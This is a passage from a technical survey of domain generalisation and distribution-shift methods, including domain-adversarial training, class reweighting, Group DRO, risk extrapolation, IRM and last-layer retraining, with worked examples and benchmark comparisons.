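Requiring invariance can also reduce accuracy when every input has the same correct label in both domains. Suppose a disease becomes more common with age, and one hospital has older patients. Age helps predict the disease at both hospitals, but it also helps identify the hospital, so DANN tends to suppress it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that requiring invariance is too strict when the domains overlap, and gives examples where ERM on the source data alone does better.

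In domain generalisation, every training domain has labels, so this conflict already arises during training. If tumours make up 50% of patches at one training hospital and 90% at another, a classifier using invariant features will have error rates at the two hospitals that add up to at least 40 percentage points.

### Where a new domain lands among the features

In domain generalisation, matching the training domains also leaves the features of the new domain unconstrained, even if the labels are balanced everywhere.

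In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) trained networks with seven methods, including ERM, Group DRO, DANN and CORAL, and then fitted new linear classifiers to the learned features to find out why the networks fail on an unseen domain. If even a classifier fitted to labelled data from the unseen domain does badly there, the features have lost information about the label. If that classifier does well but one fitted to all the domains together does badly, the features encode the label differently in different domains. If the shared classifier also does well, the features are adequate and the original classifier relied on the wrong ones.

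The first test used a version of Colored MNIST in which each domain pairs the digits with its own random colours. All the methods, including ERM, produced features that made the training domains hard to tell apart, but images from unseen domains were still easy to distinguish from training images. Error on unseen domains was usually above 80%. The features still contained the information needed to recognise the digits, but it was arranged differently in the new domains, or the classifier used the wrong part of it. The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the features and the domain. With the right penalty strength, its features were invariant across both seen and unseen domains, and its error on unseen domains fell to 9%, the same as in training. So invariance can work if it extends to the new domain, but matching the training domains usually wasn't enough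 to make it extend.

Label shift can't explain the failure on Camelyon17, because the labels are balanced at every hospital. Invariance did extend to unseen hospitals, but it didn't correlate with accuracy there. For the better models, the largest part of the error came from features that no longer separated tumour from normal tissue at the new hospital. The same happened with ERM, whose features also became more alike across hospitals during training.

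Galstyan and colleagues then tried features that clearly reveal the hospital. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, froze it and trained only a linear classifier on top. Error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch with ERM. Pretraining may account for much of that difference, and they say that the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear. But the result shows that a model can do well at a new hospital even when its features reveal which hospital a patch came from.

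### Does the theory predict which models will do well?

If the Ben-David bound captured what matters in practice, models with low source error and low divergence should do best on new domains. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested this in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS, using 100 random hyperparameter settings for each combination of dataset and training domains, then measured each term of the bound on the learned features.

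The bound was often loose because the divergence was large. $\beta$ was small, so a single classifier could have worked well on both the training and test domains, but a domain classifier could still easily distinguish them. This can happen when the domains differ along a direction that the label classifier ignores. For example, suppose one feature is high for tumour patches at every hospital, and a second records the stain, which varies between hospitals. The divergence is large, but a tumour classifier that uses only the first feature still works at every hospital.

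To see whether the bound could at least rank the models, Vedantam and colleagues computed the rank correlation between its terms and the actual error on the new domain, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Error on held-out data from the training domains had a correlation of 0.71 by itself. Adding the divergence lowered the correlation to between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on how they measured the divergence. Adding $\beta$ as well, which requires labels from the new domain, raised it to between 0.22 and 0.51, so the full bound still ranked the models less well than its first term, the held-out error, did alone.

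The divergence contains some information. When the researchers fitted separate weights to the training-domain error and the divergence for each combination of dataset and training domains, the correlation rose from 0.71 to as much as 0.77. But fitting those weights requires knowing some models' errors on the new domain. Without labels from that domain, the best single predictor was how uncertain a model's predictions were there, with a correlation of 0.73.

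Many of these networks generalised well with a high divergence, which weakens the case for training networks to reduce it. But all the networks were trained with ERM, so the study doesn't show what happens when training forces the divergence down.

### Matching each class separately

One way to address the label-shift argument is to match features across domains within each class, as class-conditional DANN does. The overall feature distributions can then differ between domains to reflect their different label proportions.

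Matching feature distributions within each class is an alternative to DANN's objective of matching them overall, because under label shift no useful features can do both. Let $A$ be the feature distribution of tumour patches and $B$ that of normal patches, the same at both hospitals. If tumour patches make up 50% of the data at one hospital and 90% at the other, the overall distributions are $0.5A + 0.5B$ and $0.9A + 0.1B$. They differ by $0.4(A - B)$, which is zero only if $A = B$, in which case the features contain no information about tumours. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves this for any number of classes, provided that no class's feature distribution is a weighted combination of the others.

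They also prove that class-conditional matching isn't always enough. Suppose the features reduce to a single test that is positive for 80% of tumour patches and 20% of normal ones at both hospitals. If tumours make up half of the patches at the first hospital, the best rule there is to follow the test, which has an error of 20%. If they make up 90% at the second, following the test still has an error of 20%, but the best rule is to answer "tumour" every time, which has an error of only 10%, because even a patch with a negative test is more likely than not to contain tumour. The classifier therefore needs to be adjusted to the new proportions even though the features match within each class.

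Without target labels, a method has to use predicted labels to match features class by class. The conditional adversarial network CDAN, for example, gives its domain classifier the model's label predictions along with the features. In domain generalisation, class-conditional matching constrains the new domain no more than plain DANN does, and on average it did no better than plain DANN in DomainBed.

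### Reweighting the classes

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, combine class-conditional matching with a correction for the proportions. They assume *generalised label shift*, which means that some featuriser gives each class the same feature distribution in both domains:

$$P_S(\phi(x) \mid y) = P_T(\phi(x) \mid y) \quad \text{for every label } y$$

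If this holds, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the classifier's source error on its worst class. To learn such features, the researchers weight each source example by $w_y$, the target share of its class divided by the source share. They then train the domain classifier to distinguish the weighted source examples from the target examples. With the right weights, matching the features no longer forces the predictions to have the wrong class proportions.

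The weights depend on the target's label proportions, which are unknown, but we can estimate them from the model's predictions. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of tumour patches and 10% of normal ones, and it flags 82% of the target patches. If $t$ is the true share of tumours in the target, then $0.9t + 0.1(1-t) = 0.82$, so $t = 0.9$. If half of the source patches contain tumour, the weights are $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for tumour patches and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for normal ones. In training, the model updates its estimate of the weights after each pass over the data.

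The table gives target accuracy in per cent. In VisDA, the source images are synthetic and the target images are real. In Office-Home (OfficeHome in DomainBed), the source and target images are in different styles. For the skewed versions, the researchers kept only 30% of the source images in half of the classes.

| Task | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted DANN | Reweighted with the true proportions |
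|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, skewed | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-Home, skewed | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

Skewing the classes reduced DANN's gain on VisDA from 13.5 points to 3.9, and reweighting restored most of the gain. On skewed digits, DANN's accuracy fell after a few passes over the data, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, while the reweighted version kept improving. This is good evidence that label shift causes at least part of that decline. However, Tachet des Combes and colleagues report the best test accuracy at any point in training, which a real user couldn't identify.

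In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested this independently by training more than 30,000 models on 560 pairs of source and target data. They made the pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables by varying the target's label proportions. Popular adaptation methods often beat training on the source alone when the proportions stayed the same, but tended to do worse than source-only training when the proportions changed severely. This was true of DANN and of non-adversarial methods such as self-training. The reweighted version of CDAN, one of Tachet des Combes and colleagues' methods, often failed to beat source-only training.

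Garg and colleagues found that a simpler correction worked better. They resampled the source so that all classes were equally common, did the same for the target using predicted labels, and adjusted the final classifier to the estimated target proportions. This often improved existing methods by 2 to 10 points when class proportions changed a lot, and made a difference of less than half a point when they hadn't changed.

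None of these corrections prevents the failure in the interval example. Both labels are equally common there, so the estimated weights are correctly all 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Generalised label shift does not hold for those features because the two classes have swapped places, but detecting the swap requires target labels. Wu and colleagues' remedy for label shift doesn't rule out the swap either, because it requires only that target features fall where source features are reasonably common. That requirement allows proportions to differ between domains, but it also allows the classes to swap.

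The corrections also need unlabelled data from the target domain. If a new hospital has supplied no slides, there are no predictions from which to estimate its share of tumours. Tachet des Combes and colleagues leave domain generalisation to future work.

### When the label rule itself changes

So far, one rule has given the right label in every domain. Under *posterior drift*, the best label for the same input depends on the domain. Making the features domain-invariant can then remove information that the model needs. For example, suppose each reviewer is a domain, and a reviewer's writing style shows how generously they award stars. ERM can learn to use the style, but DANN is trained to suppress it.

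Zhu and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a model can lose by ignoring the domain. They assume that some description of the domain, such as a reviewer's other reviews, is available at prediction time. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap in probability between the best label and the second best, given the input and the description. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that two descriptions drawn at random for the same input have different best labels. The best classifier that ignores the description then has an error rate at least $\gamma\varepsilon/2$ higher than the best one that uses it. With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, that is at least 9 percentage points. A classifier that ignores the description must give one answer per input, so its answer differs from the best label given the description with probability at least $\varepsilon/2$. Each time it differs, the probability of error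 is at least $\gamma$ higher.

Their most striking result comes from a dataset in which 1,481 annotators rated sentences for sentiment on a five-point scale, often disagreeing. ERM and Group DRO both reached 49.1% accuracy, and CORAL reached 48.4%. A model that also received the annotator's demographic profile reached 90.5%. The profile has twelve items, including age, income, region and politics, so it may nearly identify an individual. If some annotators appear in both the training and test data, the 90.5% figure overstates how well the model would do for new annotators.

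The benefit was much smaller on Amazon reviews by people who were not in the training data. Adding 20 of the reviewer's other reviews to the input raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%, and the 10th percentile across reviewers from 55.1% to 56.4%. On PACS, describing the picture's style raised accuracy by 1.4 points with a small pretrained network and by 0.2 points with a large one from the same family. The correct label in PACS doesn't depend on the style, so posterior drift is unlikely to explain why DANN did worse than ERM there.

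## Why does protecting the worst training domain not protect an unseen one?

Group DRO, like domain-adversarial training, can achieve its training objective exactly and still fail on a new domain. Group DRO's guarantee is that the loss on any mixture of the training groups can't exceed the loss on the worst group. If a new domain isn't such a mixture, the guarantee sets no limit on the loss there.

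### When the worst training domain favours the wrong feature

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built Colored MNIST so that colour, the wrong feature, predicts the label better than shape does in the training domains. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limits how accurately shape can predict the label. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that colour correlates strongly with the label in training and the correlation reverses in the test domain. The table shows how often each feature predicts the right label.

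| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Worst training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 80% | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Group DRO favours a model that uses colour, because its worst-domain accuracy is 80%, compared with 75% for one that uses shape. A model that uses both features does no better. In the first training domain, colour is right and shape wrong on 20% of images, and shape is right and colour wrong on 15%, so the most accurate rule follows colour whenever the two disagree. Comparing losses leads to the same choice, since with the best possible confidence, a model that uses only colour has a loss of 0.50 in that domain, and one that uses only shape has a loss of 0.56.

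No mixture of the training domains resembles the test domain. If a share $q$ of the images comes from the second training domain, colour predicts the label correctly for $80 + 10q$ per cent of them, which is between 80% and 90%. Matching the test domain's 10% would require $q = -7$, which is impossible because a share can't be negative.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) reports test-domain accuracies of 22.3% for Group DRO, 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for a network given only greyscale images. Group DRO's lead over ERM is about as large as the 4.6-point uncertainty in its score.

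Adding a third training domain where colour was right only 70% of the time would give shape the better worst case, so Group DRO would rely on shape instead. The test domain would still lie outside the mixtures of training domains. Group DRO can therefore succeed outside those mixtures, but only if the training domains happen to reveal that the bad feature is unreliable.

### Extrapolating with negative weights

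Krueger and colleagues extend Group DRO by allowing negative weights. In their minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), the weights on the $m$ training domains still sum to one, but each can go down to some negative number $\lambda_{\min}$. The worst case over all such weights is

$$(1 - m\lambda_{\min})\,\max_e R_e(f)\ +\ \lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(f)$$

where $R_e$ is the loss in domain $e$. Setting $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ gives Group DRO. With two domains and $\lambda_{\min} = -7$, the objective is eight times the higher loss minus seven times the lower one. In terms of error rates, colour then scores $8(0.2) - 7(0.1) = 0.9$, exactly its error rate in the test domain, while shape scores 0.25. Shape already wins when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5.

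They found a simpler version, V-REx, more stable. It adds a penalty on the variance of the losses:

$$\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(f)\ +\ \beta\,\text{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big)$$

Using error rates again, the V-REx objective is $0.3 + 0.0025\beta$ for a classifier that relies on colour and 0.5 for one that relies on shape, so shape gives the lower value once $\beta$ exceeds 80. V-REx trades a higher loss in both training domains for equal losses. On Colored MNIST, test-domain accuracy was 68.7% for V-REx and 66.1% for MM-REx, though some of the published scores came from tuning on the test set.

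Both methods assume that the new domain continues a trend visible among the training domains. If colour had predicted the label 80% of the time in both training domains, a model relying on colour would have had equal losses in the two, and the penalty would have been zero. On four DomainBed datasets, with hyperparameters chosen on the training domains, V-REx's accuracy was within one percentage point of ERM's. One of the four was Colored MNIST, where choosing hyperparameters this way favours models that use colour.

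### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM compares the best classifiers in different domains instead of their losses. Arjovsky and colleagues look for features on which one classifier is optimal in every training domain. Solving this exactly would mean training a separate classifier for each domain at every step, so their practical version uses a penalty:

$$\sum_e R_e(f)\ +\ \lambda \sum_e \left(\frac{d}{dw}\,R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

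Here $w$ is a single number that multiplies the model's outputs. The penalty is positive if changing $w$ slightly would lower the loss in some domain. Suppose a model relies on colour and is always 85% confident. It is overconfident in the 80% domain and underconfident in the 90% domain, so both domains add to its penalty. A model that relies on shape and is 75% confident has no penalty, because rescaling its outputs wouldn't lower the loss in either domain. IRM scored 66.9% in the test domain, where the best possible score for a model that ignores colour is 75%.

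The guarantee behind IRM is much narrower than this result suggests. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, features invariant across sufficiently varied training domains are invariant across all allowed domains. But the number of training domains needed grows with the number of input features. If the model reduces 100 features to a 10-dimensional summary, the theorem requires more than 100 domains. They could not prove a version for nonlinear models, although two domains were enough on Colored MNIST.

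*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) later reported that, even on simple problems, the practical version of IRM can miss the invariance it is meant to find and generalise worse than ERM, and that it is very sensitive to which examples are in the sample. The failure is clearest in versions of Colored MNIST where colour is the reliable feature and shape is not.

Krueger and colleagues also made the training domains differ in their mix of classes, digits or shades. In some of the most extreme cases, none of 340 hyperparameter settings for IRM beat guessing. For V-REx, 2% to 24% of settings did, so V-REx also depended heavily on tuning.

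### Why extrapolation is hard in theory

A theoretical analysis suggests that ERM is difficult to improve on, both inside and outside the mixtures. In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) study a game of many rounds. In each, a learner chooses a model, and an opponent then chooses weights on a fixed set of domains. They measure the learner's regret against the best single model in hindsight.

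If the opponent can choose only mixtures, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call interpolation, it can still force any learner's regret to grow at least as fast as $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. ERM on all the domains seen so far achieves this rate. After $t$ domains, one more adds regret of order $1/t$.

If the opponent can also use negative weights, as in MM-REx, the problem becomes much harder computationally. Subtracting one convex loss from another can produce a function with many local minima, and keeping the average regret per round close to zero becomes NP-hard even when the opponent fixes all its choices in advance. The effect on regret is smaller. Regret must grow at least like $\sqrt{T}$, and a version of ERM with random noise added to its objective achieves that rate if a solver can handle the hard optimisation.

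These results do not contradict the case for Group DRO in a single round, where minimising the worst loss is optimal by definition. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this goal is often too cautious, because new domains are rarely chosen to be as bad as possible for the model. Their theorems assume strongly convex losses, which deep networks do not have. The theorems also describe growth rates over many domains, and with three training hospitals a constant factor could matter more than the rate.

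### A hard domain can take all the weight

Group DRO can also put too much weight on training groups that have a high loss under any model, such as a hospital with many wrongly labelled slides. Their weight stays high because training can't bring the loss down.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. The task is to estimate the means of two distributions with a single number, using squared loss. The first distribution always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and even a perfect estimate has an expected loss of 0.25. The only estimates allowed are 0.3 and 0.6.

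| Estimate | Loss on the first | Loss on the second | Worst loss | Worst excess over the better estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6. That saves 0.03 on the noisy distribution and costs 0.21 on the clean one.

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested Group DRO on three groups that followed the same rule, but with 20% of the training labels in one group wrong. Group DRO trained a linear classifier on that group alone, in effect discarding the other two groups, which held 550 of the 1,000 examples. Its worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their own method, which favours the group whose gradient most lowers the average loss over all groups. The comparison doesn't include ERM. A flexible network could memorise the wrong labels, and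 Group DRO would then shift weight to other groups, but they report the same pattern for a ResNet-18 trained on digits.

Oren and colleagues warned of a similar problem in language modelling. Protecting every possible subset of sentences, instead of whole topics, can push a model towards invalid sentences at the expense of valid ones.

V-REx shares this weakness, because it can equalise the losses by making predictions worse in the clean domains. It did poorly in Krueger and colleagues' regression tests where the noise differed between domains, while IRM did well. In those tests, extra noise raised the loss without changing the best prediction.

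### Does this explain the DomainNet result?

A hard domain could explain Group DRO's low score on DomainNet, where it averaged 7.6 points below ERM. Its infographics mix objects with text, and its quick drawings come from a game in which people sketch in a hurry. If the network can't fit one of these domains well, Group DRO may train mostly on that domain. Most of the gap should then disappear when that domain is held out for testing.

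The scores below come from DomainBed. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reprints those for ERM, Group DRO and IRM, and *Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2024) reprints those for V-REx.

| Held-out domain | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 58.1 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 47.3 |
| Infographics | 18.8 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
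| Paintings | 46.7 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 35.8 |
| Quick drawings | 12.2 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Photographs | 59.6 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 49.6 |
| Sketches | 49.8 | 40.1 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

Group DRO loses only 7% of ERM's accuracy when infographics are held out, but between 13% and 28% when any other domain is held out. We would expect this if Group DRO gave infographics much of the weight when they were in the training set. Quick drawings don't fit the same pattern, since Group DRO still loses 24% when they are held out. The evidence is also weak because it rests on one domain, and low accuracy on unseen infographics doesn't show that they are hard to fit in training.

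IRM doesn't move weight to the domain with the highest loss, yet it averaged 33.9%, almost as low as Group DRO's 33.3%. This is evidence against an explanation that applies only to Group DRO, though the two methods may have failed for different reasons. IRM's standard errors reached 5.2 points, while Group DRO's were at most 0.6, which suggests that some IRM runs went much worse than others. V-REx averaged 33.6%, but *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that V-REx did well on infographics and quick drawings in a version of DomainNet with only two classes. So the difficulty may come from training with 345 classes rather than from the domains themselves.

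Slow training is another possible explanation. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Group DRO often took several hundred passes over the data to converge, and sometimes more than a thousand, while ERM usually converged well before 300. If Group DRO was similarly slow on DomainNet, DomainBed may have stopped it too early. Recording Group DRO's weights during training would help to distinguish these explanations.

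### Measuring each group against what is achievable

The usual remedy for hard groups is the one that Oren and colleagues used for hard topics, subtracting the loss that no model could avoid. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the worst *excess loss*:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \big[R_g(f) - R_g^*\big]$$

where $R_g^*$ is the lowest loss that any allowed model can reach on group $g$. In the example with two distributions, this selects 0.3.

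In practice $R_g^*$ is unknown. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* describes a way to estimate it for patients who have had different medical tests:

1. Split each group's patients into folds and set one aside.
2. Choose among several kinds of model by cross-validation on the remaining folds.
3. Train the chosen model on those folds and measure its loss on the fold set aside.
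4. Repeat for every fold, average the losses and subtract a margin for uncertainty.

The inner cross-validation in step 2 matters because choosing and scoring a model on the same patients would make the estimate too low. The margin protects against an estimate that is too high, which would understate a group's excess loss and give that group too little weight. An error that is the same for every group doesn't affect the choice of model. The full method lowered worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods, but it also aligns the groups' features, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the use of excess loss.

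Minimising the worst excess loss doesn't always select the better model. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case in which one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two groups, and another has 0.51 and 0.40. The best achievable losses are 0 and 0.40. The first model's worst excess is 0.50 and the second's is 0.51, so the excess-loss rule picks the first, although the second is far better on one group and almost as good on the other. Group DRO picks the second because its worst loss is 0.51, compared with 0.90 for the first.

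Minimising the worst-case excess error does not help on an unseen domain either. On Colored MNIST, the lowest achievable error rates in the training domains are 20% and 10%, and a model reaches both by following colour. Colour therefore has no excess error, while shape has 5 and 15 percentage points, so the preference for colour is stronger than under Group DRO. Agarwal and Zhang's guarantee covers only test distributions that reweight the training data, and it weakens as the reweighting becomes more extreme.

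### When the weights make no difference

Zhai and colleagues show that with squared loss, every weighting ends at the ERM model if the network fits all the training data. A similar result holds for classification with the logistic loss. A linear model that separates the classes can always lower this loss by making its parameters larger, so they grow without limit and only their direction matters. That direction approaches the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Changing an example's weight doesn't change its distance from a given boundary, so weighted training and ERM approach the same classifier. The classification result requires linearly independent inputs and weights that settle at positive values.

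Two models with the same direction make the same predictions on a new domain, so under these conditions Group DRO can't beat ERM there. This explanation assumes that the network fits all the training data, so it applies where the hard-domain explanation doesn't.

The theorem doesn't cover models whose training is stopped early, but Zhai and colleagues point out that early stopping hasn't been enough to beat ERM in most real applications. For classification with wide neural networks, they could prove a similar result only with an L2 penalty weak enough that the model still fits the training data.

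They also discuss ways to give the weights a lasting effect, such as replacing the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly as an example moves away from the boundary. The final direction then depends on the weights. This would help on a new domain only if some weighting of the training domains favoured the right feature. No weighting does so on Colored MNIST, because colour predicts the label more accurately than shape in both training domains.

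## When does Group DRO help, and do simpler methods match it?

Group DRO works better under subpopulation shift, where every test group also appears in training. In the 2019 experiments, its worst-group accuracy was well above ERM's on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Later studies with more thorough tuning attribute most of that gain to two simpler steps, giving rare groups more influence in training and choosing the model by its worst-group accuracy.

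### How much of the gain comes from balancing and tuning?

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared Group DRO with sampling either classes or groups equally often, and with *subsampling*, which randomly discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

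For each method and dataset, the researchers drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, L2 penalty, batch size and other settings, and trained five models with each. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training method | Groups used in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
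|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 (3.7) | 85.5 (1.0) | 67.6 (1.2) | 61.3 (2.0) | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling of classes | No | 82.9 (2.2) | 86.1 (0.7) | 68.0 (1.9) | 67.5 (0.6) | 76.2 |
| Equal sampling of groups | Yes | 84.3 (1.8) | 87.6 (1.6) | 69.6 (1.0) | 72.0 (1.9) | 78.4 |
| Subsampling of groups | Yes | 85.6 (2.3) | 89.1 (1.1) | 68.9 (0.8) | 71.8 (1.4) | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 (1.1) | 87.1 (3.4) | 78.0 (0.7) | 69.9 (1.2) | 80.5 |

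ERM does far better here than in the 2019 tuned comparison, where it scored 47.8% on CelebA and 63.7% on Waterbirds. That comparison varied only the L2 penalty and the stopping point, so much of Group DRO's original lead on these two datasets probably came from a narrower search for good ERM settings.

The results also allow a rough breakdown of the gain. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, ERM's score fell from 73.5% to 57.9%. Group DRO's score of 80.5% is 22.6 points higher than that. Choosing models by worst-group accuracy accounts for 15.6 of those points, equal sampling of groups for 4.9, and Group DRO's changing weights for 2.1. The 2.1 points come entirely from MultiNLI, since Group DRO and equal sampling have the same average, 81.3%, on the other three datasets.

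Group labels were also more useful for choosing a model than for training one. Group DRO scored 65.6% when the researchers chose its settings by average accuracy, about eight points lower than ERM scored when they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy.

### Where discarding data works, and where it fails

Subsampling did as well as equal sampling and depended less on tuning, although it discards most of the data. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping, equal sampling of groups lost 12.0 points on average and Group DRO lost 10.3, but subsampling lost only 1.5. This fits the theory that weights on examples stop having an effect once a model fits every training example. Subsampling can still have an effect because the maximum-margin boundary moves when the examples nearest to it are removed.

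*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, subsampling (cutting all groups to the same size) lowers the worst-group error of maximum-margin linear classifiers if the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A large group then tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one, and those examples can determine where the classifier's boundary goes. Subsampling is also faster than Group DRO, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass over the data compared with 39.

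On MultiNLI, however, Group DRO beat every balancing method by at least 8.4 points. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words involved in the spurious correlation, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing so much data cancels the benefit of breaking a mild correlation. Group DRO can penalise the correlation more flexibly.

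That explanation is a conjecture, but the MultiNLI result has held up. Group DRO also led on MultiNLI in 2019 and in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets. In that benchmark, with group labels available, it scored 76.0% on the worst MultiNLI group, compared with 72.3% for equal sampling and 68.8% for weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, at least one of these two balancing methods beat Group DRO, by 8.3, 0.7 and 2.7 points respectively. All these scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test data.

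### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing can also wait until the features are finished. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take equal numbers of examples from every group in a held-out set with group labels.
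4. Fit a new linear classifier to the features of those examples, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant features to zero.

They repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting classifiers.

DFR can work only if ERM has already learned the right features. In a test of this on Waterbirds, a network trained with ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, but it scored 93.7% when the same birds were shown against a plain grey background. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on the grey backgrounds. Another network, trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, had a worst-group accuracy of only 38.4% but scored 94.0% on the grey backgrounds. The networks with low worst-group accuracy could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

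This has limits. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the researchers could not accurately tell from the features whether the photograph showed a car or a truck.

The table compares worst-group and average accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM: worst | ERM: average | Group DRO: worst | Group DRO: average | DFR: worst | DFR: average |
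|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 98.1 | 91.4 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 95.3 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 81.4 | 74.7 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 92.1 | 69.9 | 88.9 | 70.1 | 87.2 |

DFR's worst-group accuracy is within 1.5 points of Group DRO's on three datasets and 3.0 points lower on MultiNLI. DFR has one hyperparameter to tune and needs group labels only for the held-out set. Once the features are computed, retraining the last layer takes minutes, even on more than a million images.

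The comparison isn't quite even. The Group DRO scores on the first three datasets are the published 2019 results, not new runs. DFR also trains on validation examples that Group DRO uses only for tuning. On Waterbirds, the validation examples probably include more than 100 waterbirds on land, while the training set has 56. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such labelled examples should use them to improve the model.

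When Yang and colleagues ran both methods themselves, DFR led by 12.4 points on Waterbirds and 1.4 on CelebA, but trailed by 1.0 on CivilComments. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

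### Which kinds of shift respond to balancing?

Yang and colleagues sorted their datasets by the main difference between training and test data. They then balanced the data while training either the featuriser or the classifier, and measured how many percentage points worst-group accuracy changed relative to ERM.

| Kind of shift | Problem in the training data | Balanced featuriser | Balanced classifier |
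|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one label | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For the first two kinds, balancing the classifier gives the whole benefit, which explains why DFR does well on them. When some attributes are rare, better features help a little, but a new classifier doesn't. Balancing doesn't help when attributes are missing from training, which is the case most like a new hospital.

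The benchmark's main comparison gave no method any group labels, so its version of Group DRO minimised the loss of the worst *class* instead of the worst group. The comparison therefore doesn't test standard Group DRO. The class-based version averaged 64.5% across the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM and 64.3% for equal sampling of classes. Its largest gain over ERM was on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.7%, while equal sampling of classes reached 74.3%.

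Feature-matching methods gave mixed results even with group labels. One of them, MMD, scored 83.9% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 69.1% for ERM, but 24.4% on the worst CelebA group, compared with 62.6% for ERM.

### Why a 2026 study ranks Group DRO above DFR

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026) reports that Group DRO generally corrected biased networks better than DFR did. Averaged across nine training sets, mean group accuracy was 64.7% before correction, 68.8% after DFR and 71.3% after Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.3% to 35.8% with DFR and to 48.4% with Group DRO. Group DRO outperformed DFR on five of the nine sets in mean group accuracy and on seven in worst-group accuracy.

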